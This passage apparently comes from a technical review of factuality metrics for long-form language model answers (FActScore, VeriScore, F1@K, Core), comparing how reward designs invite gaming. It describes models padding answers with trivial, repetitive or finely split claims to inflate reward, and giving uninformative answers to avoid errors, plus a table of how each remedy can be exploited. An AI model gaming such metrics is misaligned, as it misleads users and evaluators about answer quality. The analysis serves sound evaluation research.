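Jiang and colleagues show that a model can get a high score for empty text. They wrote examples of trivial and repetitive biographies and trained models to imitate them. The experiment doesn't show that a model rewarded for precision would learn to write this way without such examples.

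In training runs by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, models added correct but less relevant statements without any examples that taught them to do so. Wang and colleagues report the opposite as a common failure in their training runs, where models avoided errors by giving very short or uninformative answers.

Wang and colleagues tried three ways to prevent it:

- **A penalty for low information density.** A language model judges how informative the whole answer is. The penalty is largest for an answer with no extra detail and zero for a comprehensive one. They used this method in their main experiments, where the models still wrote fewer claims than before training.
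- **A comparison with the original model's answer.** The judge was supposed to ignore accuracy and prefer the more informative answer. This did not meaningfully increase the number of claims. Wang and colleagues suspect that the judge preferred the shorter answers because the original ones contained so many errors.
- **A reward for the number of claims.** The program divided the number of claims in the answer by the number in the original model's answer, with a maximum of 1. This produced longer answers but the lowest accuracy of the three methods on all three tests.

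The last result shows that a reward for producing more units can make a model less accurate. The ratio counted all claims, including false ones, so it rewarded the model for writing anything that would count as a claim. The all-or-nothing accuracy reward was evidently too weak to prevent this.

None of these experiments tested whether a model learns to write sentences that split into more units. VeriScore splits lists of adjectives but keeps an event together with its time and place, so a model rewarded for the number of claims could gain by writing more lists of adjectives. In the experiments by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, both training and testing used VeriScore's rules for extracting claims, although with different models. Recounting the claims with a different splitter would show how much of the increase depends on those rules.

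### Which remedies still depend on the splitter?

A remedy's score can change when an evaluator splits every answer more finely, or when one writer chooses wording that the splitter breaks into more units. The table follows from the formulas, assuming precision stays the same.

| Remedy | Every answer has twice as many units | One answer has twice as many units |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore's minimum of 10 units | Short answers can escape the penalty | The answer can escape the penalty |
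| F1@K with a fixed $K$ | Scores rise until they reach the target | The score rises until it reaches the target |
| F1@K with $K$ set to the new median | No change | The score rises until it reaches the target |
| Logarithmic reward for detail | Almost no change in the training signal | The reward rises |
| Ratio to the original answer's claims | No change | The reward rises to a maximum of 1 |
| Judge's rating of the whole answer | No direct effect | No direct effect |

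Core and TriQua remove duplicate units, which reduces the gain from repetition, but a writer can still gain from some fine splitting. For example, splitting a date of birth into a day, a month and a year gives three units. None of them entails another, so all three can remain after duplicates are removed.

Weighting units by importance could do more to prevent padding if the weights also applied to the final score. Core seems to use its weights only to select units, and then counts each selected unit equally. Suppose precision were instead the total weight of the supported units divided by the total weight of all units. In the example of Harry's birth, the total would be 8.5 whether the place and year formed one unit or two, and "Harry was born" would add almost nothing. Splitting the sentence would no longer make it count for more in a longer answer. But the weights would not settle whether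 to give partial credit. If the year were wrong, the sentence would still score 0 as one unit and 3.9/8.5, or 0.46, as two.

A judge that rates the whole answer avoids counting units, but its preferences affect the score. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found that such a judge helped keep answers relevant, while Wang and colleagues found that theirs did not make answers more detailed. Neither group checked its judge's preferences against human ratings of relevance or detail.
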